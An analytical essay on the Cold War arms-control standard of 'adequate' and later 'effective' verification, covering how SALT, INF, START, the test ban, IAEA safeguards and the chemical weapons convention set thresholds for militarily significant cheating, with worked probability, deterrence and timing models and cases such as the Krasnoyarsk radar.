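# Adequate verification and militarily significant cheating in cyber and AI agreements

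## What adequate verification meant in Cold War arms control

Adequate verification is the standard that American governments of the 1970s used to decide whether they could safely enter an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union. A treaty could meet the standard even if some breaches would go undetected, as long as the United States would detect any violation large enough to threaten its security, and would do so in time for a sufficient response. A violation of that size is called militarily significant, meaning that it is large enough to change the military balance the agreement protects. The standard was developed for missiles and bombers, which are bulky, countable and slow to build. With cyber weapons or artificial intelligence, the violation might be a few lines of code or one secret run of the computation that produces a powerful AI model. Whether the standard could also work for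 these depends on exactly what it required, and officials did not all state it in the same way.

### What a treaty limits, and what outsiders can see

An arms control agreement limits weapons, or activities such as testing that a state needs to have usable weapons. Often the limit is a number. The 1972 agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) held the two sides to roughly the intercontinental missile launchers they already had, about 1,618 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978). Its successor, SALT II, capped missile launchers and heavy bombers at a combined 2,250, with lower limits within that total for missiles that carry several warheads. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, but in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate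 to delay its debate, and the treaty never took effect, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 set the limit at zero for a whole class of missiles. The Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under it by the end of May 1991, according to Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress*.

Monitoring is collecting evidence about what another party to an agreement is doing. Verification is using that and other evidence to judge whether the party is keeping the agreement. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal 1982), a Congressional Research Service paper, makes the same distinction and counts decisions about significance and response as part of verification. For example, American monitoring found some 150 new silos under construction in Soviet missile fields in 1973. The U.S. government's 1977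 conclusion that they were launch-control posts and not missile launchers was part of verification.

The distinction mattered in Washington because different people judged monitoring and verification. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in its *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) that American agencies could monitor most of SALT II's numerical limits with high or high-moderate confidence, but some other provisions with only low confidence. A footnote explained that these grades described uncertainty in the measurements, not the military significance of that uncertainty. In a statement archived by the American Presidency Project, the Carter White House argued that the committee's findings on monitoring justified the administration's conclusion that the treaty was "adequately verifiable". The Foreign Service Journal (2009) describes a similar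 division in later practice. The Secretary of State signs a formal assessment of verification, while the intelligence agencies give the Senate a separate one on monitoring. Critics thought the two judgments had still been confused. Among assumptions that had proved false, the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* lists the idea that being able to observe is largely equivalent to being able to verify.

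Through the 1970s the United States monitored Soviet strategic forces almost entirely from outside Soviet territory. It used its own satellites, radars and other sensors, which diplomats called "national technical means". The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979) describes these sensors. Thomas Milburn, a psychologist at Ohio State University, and his research associate Kenneth Watman wrote it for a mock Senate hearing. (The CIA later released its copy, so the paper is easy to mistake for the agency's own.) By their account, satellite cameras could in good conditions pick out objects between six inches and a foot across from a hundred miles up. Infrared sensors worked at night and through camouflage, though their pictures were about ten times coarser, and radar worked through cloud.

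Missile tests revealed more than parked missiles did. Each type of missile had its own radar signature, so an unfamiliar signature indicated a new type. Satellites also intercepted telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios back to its engineers during a test flight. Analysts could use the rate of fuel flow to work out how far the missile would fly and how much it could carry.

Satellite cameras could not see inside buildings. Lowenthal points out that outsiders could not be sure what a factory made until the product left the building, and could not count the warheads on a missile once it was in its silo. Negotiators wrote the treaties around these gaps. SALT I limited launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, partly because satellites could count them. SALT II counted every missile of certain types as carrying the largest number of warheads that the type had carried in tests.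 So negotiators sometimes limited a stand-in for what worried people, because the stand-in was visible.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, SALT I and II also barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means or hiding forbidden activities from them. Under the U.S. Code, when the Secretary of State reports on whether a proposal can be verified, the Secretary must assume that the other party could use every method of concealment that the agreement does not expressly prohibit.

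### The standard from Nixon to Carter

According to Perry's *The Faces of Verification* (1977), an agreement needs no verification if the parties trust each other enough, or if violations would be so obvious or matter so little that nobody needs to look for them. Neither condition held for the SALT agreements, so each administration had to say how much verification was enough.

Under Richard Nixon, arguments over negotiating positions went through an interagency Verification Panel. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office says that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, chaired it. *Verification* (Krass, 1985), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives a definition of adequate verification that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations used with slight variations. A treaty was adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating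 that "would pose a significant military risk or affect the strategic balance", early enough for the United States to respond effectively. This standard did not require detecting smaller violations. In a February 1978 report to the Senate, summarised by the Heritage Foundation, the Carter administration conceded that some cheating under SALT II might go undetected, but maintained that any violation big enough to alter the nuclear balance would be discovered in time.

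Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, gave the best-known defence of the standard in his 1979 testimony on SALT II. He described a "double bind" for a Soviet leader considering cheating. Cheating small enough to stay hidden would have no military value, so it would hardly be worth the political risk. But "any cheating serious enough to affect the military balance would be detectable", as Krass quotes him, and in time for the United States to respond.

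This argument works well for missiles because the size of a violation determines both how much it matters and how easily the other side can see it. A hundred new silos matter more than one, and they also need more concrete, trucks and crews. The argument would fail if a violation could matter a great deal while remaining small. Krass notes that it also depends on both sides' arsenals already being so large that only a substantial effort could shift the balance. Lowenthal was concerned about breakout, a rapid move from compliance, or from small hidden violations, to a force that changes the balance. He argued that as treaties cut the permitted forces, breakout requires fewer hidden weapons, so deeper cuts call for stricter verification.

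Milburn and Watman, in the Mershon Center paper, estimated the chance that the Soviets could develop and deploy a new strategic weapon undetected. Such a weapon has to pass through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and they judged the American ability to detect every stage except research as fair to excellent. If, pessimistically, each of those four stages had only an even chance of detection, the chance that all four would escape is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent, over a programme that would take at least ten years or so. This calculation treats the stages as independent, which seems generous, since a state that has learned to hide its development work has probably learned something about hiding tests as well. The case for verification was also weaker for extra copies of an existing missile, which need no new tests. Milburn and Watman assumed, to be on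 the safe side, that the Soviets might deploy a hundred of these undetected, and they still called American verification more than adequate.

Their definition of adequacy differed from Brown's in emphasis. They considered verification adequate if it made the chance of timely discovery "high enough to deter a significant violation". On this view, much of verification's value comes from discouraging cheating. A moderate chance of being caught may deter a cautious government, but it would not reliably deter a reckless one.

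In a letter of 1 August 1979 to the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, CIA director Stansfield Turner wrote that American intelligence could monitor most of SALT II's provisions well enough to be confident that the Soviets could not gain "a substantial strategic advantage" by cheating (CIA 1979). For the few provisions where it could not, he expected the Soviets to find the risks too great for the gains. The first claim is stronger because it concerns what American sensors could detect, which was Turner's job to assess. For the provisions those sensors could not monitor well enough, he relied on a guess about Soviet motives.

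### Why officials did not ask to catch every breach

During Brown's testimony, a senator complained about the word "adequately" and asked how Mrs Brown would feel if her husband told her that he had been adequately faithful. Brown replied that in that case as in this, "I suppose it would depend upon the alternative offered". Whether verification was adequate did depend largely on the alternative, which was no treaty, and that would not have made Soviet forces any easier to see. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence made this point about SALT II, without which the Soviet Union would have been free to conceal whatever it liked.

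No amount of evidence can prove that no violation exists anywhere, because a search would also find nothing if missiles were well hidden. Krass concludes that a monitoring system required to provide such proof is bound to fail. Verification can only show that a party has broken an agreement or support the judgment that the party is keeping it.

The United States did not want to accept the inspections that even an attempt at near-certainty would have required. Paul Nitze, who had led the American side when the INF talks opened, explained this in a December 1987 address preserved in a CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Only inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal, would offer even a hope of guaranteeing that the Soviets had not hidden a missile. The Soviets would have had the same right to inspect on American soil,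 which Washington judged was not in its interest.

Nitze thought a few hidden missiles would be worth little. Their owners could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without revealing them. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* reports his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviets could keep a militarily significant secret force only at great cost and risk, and that it would become less reliable every year. Inspectors therefore did not have to find every hidden missile, provided that hidden missiles gradually became useless as weapons.

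A demand for perfect detection would also have caused practical problems. Krass observes that closer monitoring for trivial breaches raises more false alarms, and each alarm uses up analysts' time and political patience. Milburn and Watman add that verification has no value apart from the value of the treaty, and that its purpose is to secure the treaty's benefits rather than to win legal arguments.

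The United States could still take small breaches to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that SALT I's negotiators had set up for such questions, and ask for an explanation or a correction. Some critics wanted more. They argued that a government that lets small violations pass loses credibility when it objects to large ones. This is a reasonable argument for responding to the small violations a government detects, but a much weaker one for refusing any treaty under which it might miss some.

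### From "adequate" to "effective"

Ronald Reagan's administration dropped "adequate" and asked for "effective" verification. This meant that if the other side went beyond the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States would detect it early enough to respond effectively and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". Hafemeister, who worked on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's staff in the early 1990s, takes this definition from the committee's 1992 report on the START treaty, which quotes Nitze's testimony in the INF hearings.

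Nitze's definition shares much with those of the 1970s, which also required detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond effectively. His last clause adds that the response must leave the violator no better off for having cheated. Brown had asked for time to take "whatever action the situation required", which leaves open what the action should achieve. A protest, or a sanction that hurts the violator but leaves the new weapons and their advantage in place, might count as a response under Brown's wording but would fail under Nitze's.

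The clause about denying the benefits of a violation should not be given too much weight, because the administration did not always include it. In the December 1987 address in the CIA file, Nitze said the president took effective verification to mean being able to detect significant violations "in time to respond as necessary", which is consistent with Brown's standard. A list of the INF Treaty's verification aims from the summit of May and June 1988 (Reagan Library 1988) includes timely detection so that the allies can take "appropriate steps", but it also leaves out denying benefits. Krass had already dismissed the new word, "effective", in 1985 as "little more than a semantic and symbolic device", but he was writing before Nitze testified and so could not consider the one clause that does change the test.

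The larger change was in American negotiators' demands. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director, said that they would no longer confine themselves to limits that national technical means could check. They would decide which limits mattered strategically and then devise measures to verify them. He also wanted provisions that made ambiguous situations less likely. The INF Treaty put this approach into practice by allowing American inspectors to count Soviet missiles, watch their destruction, return to former missile sites at short notice and monitor what left the plant that had assembled the SS-20, the missile that had worried Europeans most.

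According to Hafemeister, Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition in the 1992 hearings on START and added that verification should detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. Baker still did not ask for every breach to be detected, but small breaches mattered again as evidence of where the other side might be heading. In 1979, the Mershon Center paper had similarly called for warning of trends that would show a Soviet intention to abandon the treaty.

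### The five-part test

The standard is less precise than its official tone suggests. Krass complains that it is useful only where people already agree on what counts as a significant risk or an effective response, and in the 1970s they did not. Lowenthal thought that nobody could precisely define a "significant" advantage in nuclear weapons. Dividing the standard into five parts, which together make up the five-part test, at least makes it clear which part an argument is about.

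1. The balance at risk is the military relationship that the agreement protects, such as each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.
2. The smallest violation that would change it is the amount of forbidden weaponry or activity below which cheating leaves that balance where it was.
3. The chance of detection is the probability that monitoring will reveal a violation of at least that size when the violator is trying to hide it.
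4. The warning time is the time between detecting a violation and the violator gaining a usable advantage from it.
5. The available response is what the other parties can do within the warning time, and it is good enough for adequate verification if it protects their security, and for effective verification only if it also denies the violator the benefit.

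## How military significance was turned into numbers

Applying the five-part test requires quantifying the smallest violation that would change the balance, for example in missiles, kilograms of plutonium or kilotons of explosive yield. Analysts chose the balance they wanted to protect, asked what a cheater would need to upset it, and estimated how much forbidden weaponry or testing that would take. They could then ask whether monitoring was likely to detect that much in time.

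### Hidden missiles under SALT II and START

Milburn and Watman assumed that the Soviet Union might deploy a hundred extra missiles undetected under SALT II. This would have put the Soviets a little over 4 per cent above the treaty's ceiling of 2,250 missile launchers and bombers. Whether that excess matters depends on what the missiles could do. If the concern is the American ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, it depends on how much of that ability the extra missiles could destroy.

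Suppose that each of the hundred hidden missiles carried ten warheads, and that Soviet planners aimed two warheads at each American silo in case one failed. The missiles could then cover 500 silos, nearly half of the 1,054 American land-based launchers. This would be alarming only if the permitted Soviet force could not already cover the silos. Covering all 1,054 takes 2,108 warheads, and a Soviet force with that many accurate warheads to spare would gain almost nothing from another thousand. Extra missiles would not help the Soviets find American submarines at sea either. On these assumptions, a hundred hidden missiles fall below the threshold, and several hundred might too.

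START, signed in 1991, lowered the ceilings for each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. The same hundred missiles would have put a side about 6 per cent over the limit on missiles and bombers, but their thousand warheads would have put it about 17 per cent over the warhead limit. American submarines would still have survived, but the margin would have been thinner, and how thin it looks depends on whether one counts missiles or warheads.

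Krass describes how analysts used "break-out scenarios" of various sizes to test how sensitive the strategic balance was to secret deployments. He thought little of these scenarios because they relied on highly simplified assumptions and mostly left politics out.

The result of any such calculation depends mostly on which balance is chosen. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator at SALT I, held that nuclear weapons existed mainly to deter the other side from using its own. On that view, a country that is sure it can retaliate can tolerate fairly large shifts in numbers, so the threshold for significant cheating is high. Nitze objected in the 1979 hearings that if nothing beyond a minimum deterrent is significant, none of SALT II's limits is strategically significant either. He had a point, because if a cheater would need a thousand hidden missiles to threaten American retaliation, a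 ceiling of 2,250 rather than 2,350 does not protect retaliation, and its defenders need some other reason for it, such as cost or predictability.

People who thought a visible lead in missiles could help a government coerce its rivals would have set the threshold far lower. *Breakout Warning* (Perry, 1977), a once-secret study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, drew on companion research suggesting that, in the Soviet view, a marked advantage might be useful for negotiation and coercion as well as for fighting a war. Counting missiles could not have settled this disagreement, because the two camps judged the hidden missiles by different standards.

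### Wiesner's curve

Jerome Wiesner, John F. Kennedy's science adviser, argued in 1961 that the threshold falls as the permitted forces shrink. He assumed that two hostile countries would disarm in stages without coming to trust each other. Early on, both would still have so many weapons that a few hidden ones would make no difference, so light inspection would do. Later, a few hidden weapons might be decisive. Wiesner drew this as a graph, which Krass reproduces. As the number of permitted weapons falls over time, so does the uncertainty that each side can accept about the other's total, and the amount of inspection rises. (None of the axes has units, so the graph gives the direction of the argument and no actual thresholds.)

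Hiding 50 missiles would give a cheater a 2.5 per cent advantage under a treaty that permits each side 2,000 missiles (2,050 against 2,000), but a 50 per cent advantage under one that permits 100 (150 against 100).

The effect on retaliation is easier to see in a crude model of an attack. Suppose that every missile carries one warhead, that the attacker needs two to destroy one missile on the other side, and that it fires everything it has. Under the higher ceiling, an attacker that complies has 2,000 missiles, which destroy 1,000 and leave the victim with 1,000. Another 50 hidden missiles destroy 25 more, which leaves 975. Under the lower ceiling, the 100 permitted missiles destroy 50, and the hidden ones cut the survivors from 50 to 25. A country with 975 surviving missiles can still retaliate, but a government with 25, some of which may fail or meet missile defences, might be less sure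 that it could.

Krass thought the curve was almost certainly wrong as a general account of how disarmament relates to verification. If it were right, he argued, demands for verification should have eased after 1961, because both arsenals grew, but they became stricter. He faulted the model for relying on counts of weapons, when the important changes had been in accuracy, reliability and mobility, and for assuming that political significance follows military significance. He also cited an early critic, Richard Falk, who found it implausible that distrust would stay constant through disarmament, because the two sides would either come to trust each other more or not disarm very far.

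The historical objection is weaker than it looks. Krass himself reports that the American total in 1984 was not much greater than in 1960, so only the Soviet total really tests the prediction. Wiesner could also be right about how much damage 50 hidden missiles could do even if he was wrong about what politicians will demand. Falk's objection is more serious, because it concerns whether anyone would hide the missiles. But a government deciding whether to cut its force to 100 missiles cannot count on trust that has yet to develop. The Palme Commission, an international group on disarmament, still accepted Wiesner's conclusion in 1982.

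### A tonne of plutonium or eight kilograms

Analysts set thresholds for nuclear material at both ends of Wiesner's curve. At the high end, Frank von Hippel and Barbara Levi proposed in 1984 that the superpowers stop producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. They would have considered the ban adequately verifiable if monitoring had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production totalling more than a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. Krass points out that such monitoring could miss as much as 1 per cent of the stockpile a year, which was 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium or a tonne of plutonium. He estimated that this was enough for at least 1,000 weapons.

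A threshold of one per cent a year is defensible in military terms. Cheating on that scale would hardly upset the balance, and the cheater would also have to make the weapons, find missiles or aircraft to carry them and fit them into its war plans, all in secret. But a threshold that satisfies strategists may be impossible to defend in public. Harold Brown warned that a president who accepted a certain number of illicit Soviet bombs a year as adequate verification would quite likely end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

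Countries that have promised to have no nuclear weapons are at the low end of the curve. A percentage of the permitted force is useless as a threshold for them because their permitted force is zero. The change that matters is the first bomb, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects these countries' nuclear plants, uses an absolute amount called the significant quantity. It defines this as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded".

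The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent the fissile isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. For less enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment for use in a bomb, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures include the material a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so they are higher than the amount in a finished weapon. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002).

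For the same metal, one threshold is a tonne a year and the other is 8 kg. Both are reasonable, because a tonne would have added about 1 per cent to a superpower's stock, while 8 kg could give a country its first nuclear weapon. Both thresholds use kilograms as a proxy for bombs, as SALT used launchers as a proxy for warheads. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers AI agreements that would use specialised chips as a proxy for dangerous models.

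The IAEA also has to look for both sudden and gradual removal, since a country could take the 8 kg all at once or take two-thirds of a kilogram a month for a year. Inspectors might notice a sudden removal at their next visit, but may notice a slow one only when they compare the plant's recorded inputs, outputs and stocks over the whole period and find that the totals do not match.

### How large a secret nuclear test would have to be

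The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions of any size, but nobody can detect them all. The military significance of cheating depends on what a country could learn from a test small enough to hide. To assess this, the National Academy of Sciences listed what a country could achieve in each range of explosive yield and whether it could conceal the test. Yields are in tons or kilotons (thousands of tons) of TNT.

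| Yield of test | Country with much test experience | Country with little test experience | Could it hide the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 ton | Check that a warhead will not go off in an accident; validate a simple 10-ton weapon | Accident checks, with difficulty | Probably |
| 0.1 to 10 tons | Validate a simple weapon of about 100 tons | Accident checks | Probably |
| 10 tons to 1–2 kilotons | Prove compact weapons of up to 1–2 kilotons; partly develop the first stage of a hydrogen bomb | Make simple fission bombs somewhat lighter and more efficient | Sometimes |
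| 1–2 to 20 kilotons | Develop low-yield boosted bombs; fully test some first stages and small hydrogen bombs | Much the same, but more slowly | Unlikely |
| Over 20 kilotons | Develop new boosted and hydrogen bombs | Eventually develop both | No |

A boosted bomb uses a small amount of nuclear fusion to get a much bigger explosion from its plutonium or uranium. A hydrogen bomb uses one nuclear explosion, the first stage, to set off a second. These designs would let a new nuclear power put far more destructive force on a missile. They need tests above 1 or 2 kilotons, about the yield at which the Academy thought concealment would stop being practical. Brown's double bind therefore seems to hold, although the margin is narrow. Just below that yield, an experienced country could still do part of the work on a new first stage. But the Academy argued that a country with fully tested first stages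 would only reduce its confidence in its arsenal by deploying one it had not fully tested.

Ten years later, the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) looked at detection from the cheater's side. Monitoring agencies usually quote the yield that they would detect 90 per cent of the time. A cheater wants the yield that they would detect at most 10 per cent of the time, which is about three times smaller. The committee converted earthquake magnitude into yield with a formula for explosions in hard rock that carries seismic waves well:

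magnitude = 4.45 + log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

In Asia, Europe and North Africa, the treaty's main seismic stations had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a magnitude 3.4 event, which corresponds to an explosion of 90 tons. They had a 10 per cent chance of detecting a magnitude 3.0 event, which corresponds to 35 tons.

A cheater could test a larger device by muffling it, which means setting it off in a big underground cavity so that less of the energy shakes the surrounding rock. In the best result on record, an American test of 380 tons in a salt cavity produced seismic waves about as strong as those of an ordinary 5.4-ton explosion, a reduction by a factor of 70. Multiplying 35 tons by 70 gives nearly 2.5 kilotons. For hard rock, the committee assumed a factor of 20 to 40, which gives 0.7 to 1.4 kilotons.

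The committee set the practical limit below 2.5 kilotons for three reasons. An earlier, larger nuclear explosion had made the cavity for the 380-ton test, which nobody could repeat in secret. A Soviet test above a kiloton reduced the signal by a factor of only 10 to 20. Seismic stations closer to the site would also pick up weaker signals. The committee concluded that a cheater in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below 1 kiloton to keep the chance of detection at or under 10 per cent. After half a century of argument about muffling, experts generally agreed that it was impractical above 10 kilotons, but the National Research Council still had to make the case that secret tests between 1 and 10 kilotons were impractical too.

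A country that cheats repeatedly is more likely to be caught. If each test has a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice, the chance that two tests both escape is 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), and for three it is 73 per cent. Countries have historically needed several tests to become confident in a new weapon. But the committee accepted that a single test might let a nuclear power confirm that it had fixed a faulty warhead, or let a newcomer confirm that its first implosion bomb worked.

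According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, supporters of the treaty hold that any test small enough to hide would be too small to affect the strategic balance, while opponents believe that such tests could put the United States at a serious disadvantage. The National Academy of Sciences' table supports the first view for Russia and China, because both already had well-tested weapons that could devastate the United States. It gives less support for that view with smaller nuclear powers, because the Academy thought that India or Pakistan could improve its weapons much more, relative to what it had, than Russia or China could with the same number of tests. Wiesner's point about missiles applies here to the knowledge gained from testing. Some dangerous weapons need no test. The United States used the Hiroshima bomb without having tested the design,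 and South Africa built six lighter bombs of the same general type without a nuclear test.

### A ton of chemical agent

When the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, the disputed figure was one ton of agent. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told senators in 1994 that even one ton might have a military impact in certain limited circumstances, but that the militarily significant amount depended on the scenario. James Woolsey, then the CIA's director, had testified that he could not claim high confidence in detecting violations, especially small ones. Opponents concluded from the two statements that nobody could effectively verify the treaty.

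The one-ton figure came from imagining an attack, not from comparing stockpiles, since Russia alone declared about 40,000 tons under the convention. A ton of nerve agent might close a port or an airfield for a time, or kill a great many unprotected civilians. It would do much less against troops with masks and suits, so the amount that counts as significant partly depends on the defender's preparations. The military had a figure to argue about for chemical weapons, but none was ever set for biological weapons.

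### The odds of finding a violation by sampling

A threshold also affects the chance of detection, because a larger violation usually leaves more to find. If a treaty covers 100 declared sites, one of which is in violation, and inspectors visit 20 at random, they have a 20 per cent chance of visiting the violating site.

If five sites are violating, the inspectors fail only when they miss all five. Eighty of the 100 sites go unvisited, so the first violating site escapes with a probability of 80/100. If it does, 79 of the other 99 sites are unvisited, so the second escapes with a probability of 79/99, and so on. The chance that all five escape is

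80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

and the inspectors therefore have about a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one. In general, if N is the number of sites, v the number violating and n the number inspected, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(N − v, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a.

If a cheater needs five sites to build a militarily significant force, 20 visits give inspectors a fair chance of catching it, but the chance is poor if it needs only one. To raise the chance of detection to 90 per cent, inspectors would have to visit 37 sites in the first case and 90 in the second.

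The formula assumes that an inspector always recognises a violation, that the cheater cannot move it before the inspector arrives, and that every violating site is on the list. If inspectors recognise a violation only half the time, the chance of finding the single violating site drops from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. If the site is not on the list, the chance is zero. Baker notes that the IAEA's earlier inspections, which concentrated on declared plants, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

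Even a good sample can be ambiguous. Krass describes a scheme for mobile missiles in which each side would shuffle a fixed number of launchers among many more shelters and open some shelters at random for the other side's satellites to photograph. Suppose there are 1,000 shelters, the treaty allows 100 launchers, and the owner opens 50 shelters. An honest owner would show five launchers on average, and one who had hidden 50 extra would show seven or eight. A count of six is consistent with either case. Krass argued that an analyst who expects compliance and one who expects cheating can both see the same photographs as confirmation.

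### How high the chance of detection has to be

According to Krass, someone who wants assurance may ask for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a secret nuclear test, while someone concerned with deterrence may settle for 30 per cent.

Let G be what a government would gain from cheating that nobody discovers, and L what it would lose if caught, both compared with keeping the agreement. Let p be the chance of detection. The government gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so the average value of cheating is

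(1 − p)G − pL

Cheating does not pay when this is less than zero, which is to say when pL is greater than (1 − p)G. Adding pG to both sides gives p(G + L) > G, and so the deterrence condition is

p > G / (G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, the chance of detection has to exceed 50 per cent to deter cheating. If the loss is nine times the gain, anything over 10 per cent is enough. Krass's 30 per cent is enough when the loss is more than about two and a third times the gain, and 90 per cent is necessary when the gain is nine times the loss. In the sampling example, the 68 per cent chance deters a government unless the gain is more than about twice the loss, while the 20 per cent chance deters it only if the loss is more than four times the gain.

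The calculation assumes that a government which is caught keeps none of its gain. Suppose instead that it keeps a fraction k, perhaps because the hidden missiles stay where they are and the other side merely protests. The condition becomes

p > G / ((1 − k)G + L)

If the cheater keeps the whole gain, so that k is 1, this reduces to p > G/L. When the gain and the loss are equal, even certain detection leaves the cheater no worse off than if it had complied. This supports the clause in Nitze's definition about denying the violator the benefit, because in this model taking away the gain can do as much for deterrence as better satellites.

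Nobody can measure G and L precisely, however, and they are hardest to know for the government that matters. Krass thought that game theory gave an interesting qualitative picture of such decisions but was hopelessly inadequate for real verification problems. The IAEA expects better detection to deter more, but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". It does set detection probabilities for its inspectors' work. For example, a plan might require inspectors to count the fresh fuel items at a plant and check enough of them to have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a gross defect.

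For some governments, L is not a loss. The National Research Council observed that a country may test a weapon to show the world that it has one, as North Korea did. Detection is then part of what the government wants, so no value of p will deter it.

### Whether there is time to respond

Detection also has to come early enough. Let T be the time from the start of a violation until the violator has a usable advantage. The other side needs time to detect the violation, time to decide what to do, and time to carry out its response. The timing condition is

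detection time + decision time + response time < T

Warning time is T minus the detection time, so the condition is the same as requiring that deciding and responding together take less than the warning time.

Perry estimated that developing and deploying a new intercontinental missile would take four to eight years, which could give the United States time to respond. If the Soviets needed six years and the United States took two to notice, one to decide and two to respond, it would finish with a year to spare. If the Soviets needed only four years, it would finish a year late. Perry expected cruise and mobile missiles to take less time to develop, and to be easier to deploy without the large construction works that usually gave warning.

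He also worried about how long governments take to decide. Finding a large number of hidden missiles would be unambiguous, but it would come after the breakout. Earlier signs, such as launch platforms for an unidentified missile, would probably not prompt a major American reaction by themselves. In practice, governments may wait for better evidence and lose the time that early detection had gained.

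Nuclear material leaves far less room. The IAEA estimates a conversion time for each material, which is how long a country would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb:

- 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal
- 1 to 3 weeks for their pure compounds, with mixtures and scrap towards the longer end
- 1 to 3 months for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel
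- 3 to 12 months for uranium of lower enrichment

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes IAEA guidance that detection time should roughly match conversion time, which is the time needed to turn nuclear material into bomb parts. Inspectors may allow longer in a country where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity. The agency's traditional goals were to detect a sudden diversion within one month for unused plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for used fuel and a year for less enriched uranium. The one-month goal is longer than the conversion time for metal, so a country could take plutonium metal the day after an inspection and finish making bomb parts before the next one.

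The conversion times cautiously assume that the country has already built its conversion plant, practised the process with substitute materials, and made and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. Intelligence agencies might notice some of that work and give earlier warning. But if detection takes as long as conversion, other governments have almost no time to decide and respond beyond the days or weeks the country needs to move the material and assemble the weapon. Safeguards can then give an alarm, but the timing condition holds only if those governments have a response ready.

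The timing condition also changes the meaning of p in the deterrence condition to the chance of detection while there is still time to act. Suppose that monitoring has a 20 per cent chance each year of discovering a secret programme, that the programme takes six years, and that deciding and responding take three. The chance of discovery at some point in the six years is about 74 per cent, but only discovery in the first three years leaves enough time to respond, and the chance of that is about 49 per cent. If the violator could finish in three years, the same monitoring would still discover the programme about half the time, but never early enough to complete a response.

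## Where the standard was disputed and where it failed

The United States detected several Soviet and Russian treaty violations early enough to leave years for a response. But officials, senators and outside critics disagreed about whether the violations were large enough to matter, and Washington often had no response that would bring Moscow back into compliance. Detection itself was inadequate for biological weapons, where Western intelligence underestimated an enormous illegal programme for well over a decade.

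### The Krasnoyarsk radar and the SS-25

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles because a nationwide defence might have stopped the other side from retaliating. Large radars would have taken longest to build of any part of such a defence, so the treaty required each side to put new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards. There they could see an attack coming but would be badly placed to guide interceptors over the interior. In 1983 American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. According to the Heritage Foundation, it was about 465 miles from the nearest border and faced inwards across some 2,250 miles of Soviet territory. American analysts took about 18 months to notice the construction because they had no reason to look there.

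SALT II allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile. The Soviets named the SS-24 as theirs and then tested the SS-25, which they called a permitted modernisation of an older missile. The Reagan administration judged the SS-25 to be a second new type.

In 1987 the Heritage Foundation considered both violations militarily significant, but much of its argument would hold even if they were not. It argued that the Soviets had broken their agreements on purpose and faced almost no consequences. By its account, complaints to the Standing Consultative Commission had achieved little, Congress was divided, Western trade and credit continued, and the prospect of new agreements had delayed American weapons such as the MX missile. If that was right, Soviet leaders had learned that little would happen if they were caught, and later treaties would deter them less.

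Hafemeister accepted that the radar was a clear violation but judged that it would not have helped significantly in shooting down American missiles. A radar cannot stop a missile without interceptors, and the treaty limited the Soviets to 100, all around Moscow. The critics' best reply is that radars take years to build, so a government that had already built them could put up the rest of a nationwide defence with less warning. But a single radar would have left most of that work to do, and satellites could have seen most of it.

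Hafemeister records a violation involving the SS-25 but does not assess its significance. American intelligence believed that the missile carried one warhead, in which case the Soviets would have needed more than 2,000 missiles to aim two warheads at each American silo. The Heritage Foundation thought each missile could carry three, which would have reduced the number needed to about 700. The missile's mobility was a better reason to worry, because it made extra missiles easier to hide.

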